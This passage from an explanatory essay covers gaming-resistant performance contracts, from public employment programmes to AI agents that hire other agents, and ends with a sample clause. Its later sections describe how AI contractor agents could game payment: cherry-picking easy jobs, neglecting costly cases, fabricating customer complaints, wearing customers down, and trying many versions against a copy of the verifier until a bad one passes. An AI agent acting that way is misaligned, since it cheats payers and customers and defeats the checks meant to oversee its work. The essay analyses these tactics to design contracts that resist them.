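These complaints come from customers who wanted lower bills, and satisfied customers had less reason to post. They show that disputes occur, but not how often the counts are wrong. They also don't show that either company designed its AI to make people give up, although both pricing schemes could reward that.

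In May 2026 Zendesk introduced a further check. After 72 hours without a reply from the customer, a language model reviews the conversation and classifies the problem as solved or unsolved by the AI. Zendesk charges only for solved problems. Businesses can see the result and the reason for it in each conversation, according to Zendesk's guide to the new prices. This check should remove many obvious errors, but Zendesk still runs the model and loses revenue whenever the model rejects a resolution.

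A verifier that reads only the conversation also can't tell whether the customer gave up on the AI and phoned instead. An August 2026 post on Intercom's forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked whether businesses check for this. A business could check by comparing the resolutions it paid for with the phone calls and emails it received afterwards.

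## Which contract terms resisted gaming, and whether AI agents could use them

Zendesk responded to complaints about its counts by adding a check. Payers in the human cases tried eight main kinds of term, and each stopped some gaming but not all of it.

| Term | Gaming it stopped or reduced | Gaming it left or caused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every assigned case | Turning away hard cases, at Peterborough | Neglect of people whom help won't change | Disputes over who belongs on the list |
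| Pricing by difficulty | Little, in the Work Programme | Parking within each price group, and extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage | Data on every case, and overpayment when labels are wrong |
| Independent measurement | False reports of learning, in Rajasthan | Anything the definition of success allows, as in Utah | Testers, surveys and delay |
| Comparison group | Payment for results that would have come anyway | Parking, and payment for luck | Large groups, years of waiting, and sometimes people who go without help |
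| Cap on payment | Runaway claims for waste gas | Gaming up to the cap | No reward for real results beyond it |
| Partial fixed payment | Some of the profit from a false or well-timed result | Payment for doing very little | A bigger loss for the payer when results are poor |
| Effort standard | Part of the buyer's gain from obstruction, in the Auris sale | Token effort, where contractors wrote their own standards | Monitoring, or years in court |
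| Right to revise the measure | Well-timed exits from American job training | New gaming of the new measure | Delay, and uncertainty for the contractor |

The Russian factories come closest to a test of a single term, because waste rose abruptly after two projects dropped their caps. The other contracts differed in many ways, so they don't show how much each term reduced gaming on its own.

### Who decides, and who sets the price

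The two terms that best resisted gaming were counting every assigned case and measuring results independently. Both take a decision away from someone with money at stake, and neither requires the payer to know what help costs. They work only if the list of cases and the evidence also come from someone without such a stake, which was not true of enrolment in Rajasthan or of Gavi's audits.

A comparison group protects the payer's money but doesn't reduce parking, and it is slow to design. Mason and colleagues report that Peterborough's contract took the equivalent of two and a half years of one person's full-time work to develop.

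Pricing by difficulty did worse because it depends on a number the payer seldom knows. Doyle, Nightingale and colleagues (2024), in *Effective contracting of employment and health services*, a review for the British government, list such pricing among the remedies for gaming, along with minimum service requirements and more detailed specifications. They warn that these remedies can limit providers' flexibility.

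The right share of fixed payment is just as uncertain. Doyle and colleagues found that outcome payments made up 30% of the total in some American schemes and over 90% in the Work Programme, and they could not recommend one design for all. A larger fixed share makes false successes less profitable, but it also makes real help less profitable. Suppose a contractor earns 1,000 per success and can spend 200 on help that raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. The help brings in 250 on average. If the payer halves the price per success and makes up the difference with a fixed fee, the help brings in only 125, which is less than it costs, and a contractor that cares only about money stops providing it.

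Some payers compromise by paying for progress towards the final result. Mason and colleagues cite reports that this reduced creaming in parts of Supporting People, a British housing support programme. But progress is harder to define than whether someone got a job, and a contractor can log a training course whether or not anyone learned from it.

Effort standards need a benchmark, which the sellers of Auris had, and somebody able to monitor compliance, which the Work Programme lacked.

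The right to revise a measure matters because payers rarely foresee every way to game it. A payer who lacks this right may have to wait for the contract to end, as happened with most of the HFC-23 projects. But if the right is unlimited, the payer can change the target whenever a payment comes due. A fair version would require notice, apply changes only to future cases, and let the contractor leave.

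### Australia's provider ratings

Australia contracted out its employment services in 1998 and for many years policed providers with star ratings as well as payments. A statistical model predicted how many of a provider's clients would find work, given their characteristics and the local job market, and the rating depended on how the provider's results compared with that prediction. Low-rated providers could lose business. From June 2010 the government published ratings for individual sites every quarter, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' dataset *Job Services Australia Provider Performance*.

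The contractors also faced much outside scrutiny. *Measuring performance in Australia's Job Network (C)* (2007), a teaching case, mentions parliamentary committees, the audit office, academics and the OECD, and says that the government estimated the services' impact as well as counting results.

Adjusting for caseload makes comparisons between providers fairer. A provider that finds jobs for 13 clients when the model predicts 10 gets a higher rating than one that finds jobs for 40 when the model predicts 40. But a provider can still raise its rating most by spending time where each hour adds the most jobs, so it has little incentive to help a client who needs two years of support.

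The long-term record is consistent with this. The share of clients in the service for more than five years rose from about 7% in 2010 to about 20% a decade later. It fell in 2020, then returned to about 20%, where it has stayed since 2024. This doesn't prove that providers parked people, since people with the most serious problems are left when others find work.

The current system, Workforce Australia, began in 2022 and rates providers as high, moderate or low. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Provider Performance Framework*, a training course for providers, explains the rules. The ratings cover lasting employment, progress towards it, service to clients, service to employers, and compliance. A low rating in any of these areas makes the overall rating low. One measure tracks whether a provider regularly serves everyone on its caseload. It is aimed at parking, although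 a short and useless appointment might satisfy it. A provider can miss the top rating for employment if its results for Indigenous clients lag behind those for other clients.

An exercise in the course shows how rating thresholds influence what providers work on. An imaginary provider has low ratings for compliance and for keeping Indigenous clients in work for six months, and it wants to raise its overall rating from low to moderate. The correct answer is to work on compliance, because the provider's rating for employment as a whole is already moderate. A trainee who chooses the Indigenous clients gets the reply "Your strategy missed the mark". American training centres reasoned similarly when they decided which failures to record in June.

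The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations was still publishing quarterly ratings in 2025, and they count towards each provider's annual licence review. But in 2026 the government conceded in the department's discussion paper, *Shaping the future of employment services*, that the system still encouraged providers to concentrate on people who are more likely to get a job, at the expense of those further from work (creaming and parking). Among clients who had been with a provider long enough to count, 22.7% had achieved a job lasting at least six months. The paper also says lengthy contract reviews limit the government's ability to deal quickly with poor conduct.

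The government now plans three separate services with different incentives for providers, including an intensive service for people furthest from work. It expected to start the intensive service in selected places in late 2026. CPD's *Shaping the future of employment services* (2026), a joint submission in reply to the discussion paper, recommends "formal relational contracts" for that service, in which government and provider treat their agreement as an evolving partnership. Such contracts could make it easier to revise a bad measure, but they depend on both sides expecting to keep working together.

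### What changes when the parties are AI agents

Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that developers typically create an agent for one task and then discard it, so penalising the agent is useless. Such an agent also has no partnership to protect. The company behind it may care about its own reputation, but only if the agent's record follows the company. Otherwise the company can replace an agent that has a bad record with an identical copy under a new name.

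Ratings of agents are easy to manipulate in other ways too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that one owner can run many seemingly unrelated agents to distort a reputation system. It also notes that an agent can build a good record by creaming, or accepting only simple jobs.

Ye and Tan propose limits instead of penalties, with software outside the agent enforcing them by stopping it. In a test on 70 coding problems, agents with a budget and a limit of three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no budget and up to six rounds. The share of problems they solved fell from 60% to 53%, a difference that may be due to chance. Like a cap on carbon credits, such a limit contains the payer's loss without improving the work. An agent can still exceed its budget somewhat, because the software can count the tokens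 used by a call to the model only after the call has finished. In another test, one agent had used 56,000 tokens by the time the software stopped it at a budget of 40,000.

Some problems become easier with AI agents. A program can assign jobs at random for almost nothing, and for some digital work it can run the same case with and without the contractor, which was impossible at Peterborough. Suppose a contractor charges for each bug it fixes. The payer can also give every bug to a cheap standard model, and pay only for fixes to bugs that model fails to fix. Each case then has its own baseline, so the contractor gains nothing by picking bugs the standard model can fix. This works only when an attempt changes nothing until somebody accepts the result, which rules out refund disputes, for example, because a payer can't settle the same dispute twice with the same customer.

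Checking may also become easier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a payer keep splitting a job until someone can verify each part, for example with a software test or a mathematical proof. A payer that wants a booking website could commission the calendar, the payment form and the confirmation emails separately, each with its own tests. The payer could then detect parking, because a neglected part would fail its tests.

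The whole can still fail when every part passes. The calendar might use London time and the emails New York time, so customers turn up five hours late. The payer therefore also needs a test for the assembled website, and has to think of it in advance. Some work is also hard to split. A payer commissioning a report on whether to enter a new market can verify every figure in it, but not whether the recommendation is wise. If only verifiable parts trigger payment, the contractor has the same reason to neglect the rest as Holmstrom and Milgrom's home remodeller.

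Tomašev and colleagues accept that some work will remain subjective, and they suggest a procedure for disputes. The contractor puts down a deposit before starting, and the payer can challenge the result within a set period by matching the deposit. If the two sides can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. They also want contracts to protect the contractor, with compensation if the payer cancels and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. All this costs money, so they expect small, routine jobs to bypass it.

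AI contractors also have an advantage over the verifier that human contractors lacked. If both run on the same model, the verifier may miss the contractor's mistakes. A contractor with its own copy of the verifier can also test submissions before sending one. If the verifier wrongly approves 5% of bad submissions, and its errors on different versions are independent, a contractor that tests 50 bad versions has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. Job training centres had to learn from experience over several years, while an agent might run these tests in minutes.

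The payer can use a different model as verifier, keep its instructions secret and accept only one submission. But if the instructions are secret, an honest contractor can't be sure what it has to do to get paid. A better compromise may be to publish the standard and keep secret which cases the verifier will examine and which tests it will run.

Liability becomes harder to enforce when agents subcontract. Tomašev and colleagues would make each agent answer for everything it delegates. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A claims its loss from B, and B claims from C. They also suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent with no money can't cover a loss, so the contract needs to name a company or person who will pay, or require insurance or a deposit.

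### Audits, penalties and deposits

Suppose an AI contractor earns 10 from every false claim that nobody catches. The verifier audits 5% of claims at random, and an audit exposes 80% of the false ones, so the chance of catching a false claim is 4%. False claims lose money on average if

*c* × *P* > (1 − *c*) × *G*

Here *c* is the chance of catching a false claim, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from a claim that gets through. In this example, 0.04 × *P* must exceed 0.96 × 10, so *P* must be more than 240, which is 24 times the gain.

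If the contractor has put down a deposit of 40 and the payer can't reach any other assets, the payer can collect only 40 of a 240 penalty. With a penalty of 40, the chance of catching a false claim has to exceed 20% to deter false claims. Since an audit exposes 80% of false claims, the verifier must audit more than 25% of claims.

The table shows how the necessary share of audits depends on what the payer can collect and how good the audits are.

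| Penalty the payer can collect | Share to audit if audits expose 80% of false claims | Share to audit if audits expose 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | More than 5% | More than 20% |
| 90 | More than 12.5% | More than 50% |
| 40 | More than 25% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 0 | Even 100% is not enough | Even 100% is not enough |

The last column could describe a contractor that has practiced against a copy of the verifier. With a deposit of 40, even auditing every claim would not deter it.

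Audits also hurt honest contractors when the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose an audit wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and the contractor then loses both its fee of 10 and the penalty. An honest contractor loses an average of 0.25 per claim under either a 5% audit rate with a penalty of 240 or a 25% audit rate with a penalty of 40. However, its income is more erratic when audits are rare and penalties are large.

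The deposit also has to cover every claim that is still open to audit. Suppose a contractor submits 100 false claims at once against a single deposit of 40, and an audit of 25 catches about 20. The contractor forfeits the deposit and is paid nothing for those 20, but it collects 800 on the rest and disappears.

A payer that withholds payment until the audit ends may not need a deposit. The Work Programme cut a contractor's whole bill by the share of sampled claims that failed. If each claim earns 10 and audits expose only 80% of false claims, that rule recovers an average of 8 per false claim, so lying is still profitable. Cutting the bill by one and a half times the failure rate would make lying unprofitable. For example, suppose a contractor submits 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the verifier audits 50. On average, the sample contains five false claims and the audit exposes four,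 a failure rate of 8%. The payer cuts the 10,000 bill by 12%, or 1,200, which is more than the 1,000 that the false claims added.

This rule needs a large, random sample, since one extra failure among 50 would cost the contractor another 300. The rule also can't take more than the whole bill, so a contractor that submits only false claims risks only the effort of writing them.

### A sample clause

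Consider again the online shop whose agent hires a support company's agent to handle complaints. Suppose 1,000 refund disputes and 1,000 simple complaints, such as lost passwords, arrive each month. A performance clause that uses most of the terms above might read:

1. The shop's software labels each complaint as a refund dispute or a simple complaint before the support company sees it. Only complaints from customers with a paid order count.
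2. The software sends a random 90% of each kind to the support company, which must answer all of them within a day. The other 10% go to a fixed version of the shop's existing support software, which neither side may change.
3. A complaint is resolved if the customer has received any refund due and does not contact the shop about it again, by any channel, for 14 days.
4. The shop pays $0.20 for every complaint it assigns, plus $9 for each extra refund dispute resolved and $1 for each extra simple complaint resolved. "Extra" means above the fixed software's success rate. The most the shop can owe is $4,000 a month, which it puts in escrow in advance.
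5. A verifier that both sides approve, and that runs on a different model from either agent, checks a random 20% of resolved complaints and of the labels. It reduces the count of resolved complaints by one and a half times the share that fail. The same check applies to the fixed software.
6. If the shop does not decide on a refund request within two days, the dispute counts as resolved.
7. Either side may propose a new measure for the following month, and may leave if the other refuses.

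Suppose the fixed software resolves 20% of refund disputes and 60% of simple complaints. The support company can raise these rates to 50% and 90%, at a cost of $2 per dispute and $0.20 per simple complaint. If it helps everyone, it resolves 270 extra complaints of each kind. The shop pays $3,060: $2,430 for the disputes, $270 for the simple complaints and $360 in fixed fees. The company spends $1,980.

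Creaming is difficult under this clause, because the company can't choose its complaints and an unanswered one still counts. But the company could invent complaints, much as the chemical factories made extra gas. An agent could pose as a customer, buy a jacket, dispute the order, get its money back and declare itself satisfied. This would cost the company almost nothing and earn it up to $9. Requiring a paid order doesn't prevent this, so the shop would also have to check who its customers are.

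The $9 price removes most of the reason to park refund disputes. Working on an average dispute brings in $2.70 and costs $2. But if a dispute also involves a courier, the same improvement might cost $4, and the company's agent would do best to send a polite reply within a day and do no more work on it. The shop could add a third price for such cases, though the agent may still be able to sort disputes by cost more finely than the shop can label them.

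False reports are less of a problem because the company doesn't report its own results, but it could wear customers down until they stop replying. If the verifier exposes 80% of these false resolutions, each one in a refund dispute earns the company $9 and costs it $10.80 on average. The rule stops working if the verifier exposes fewer than two-thirds of them, which could happen if it reads the messages without asking the customers.

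Escrow stops the shop from refusing to pay, but the shop could still label refund disputes as simple complaints and save $8 on each extra one resolved. The verifier checks labels for this reason. The shop could also delay refunds to keep disputes open. The two-day limit discourages this, but it also gives the support company a reason to send hundreds of refund requests late on a Friday.

The cheapest trick would be to improve the service that sets the baseline. Giving the 100 disputes in the comparison group the same help as the others would cost about $200, raise their success rate to 50%, and wipe out the $2,430 the shop owes for disputes. The clause prevents this by freezing the software. A payer could hardly freeze a team of human staff in the same way, so this protection works better with AI.

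The comparison group is also small. With only 100 disputes, chance can move its success rate by about 8 percentage points either way. That would change the payment by roughly $650, more than the $630 profit the company expects to make on refund disputes. The two sides could settle accounts every six months instead, if the support company can wait that long.
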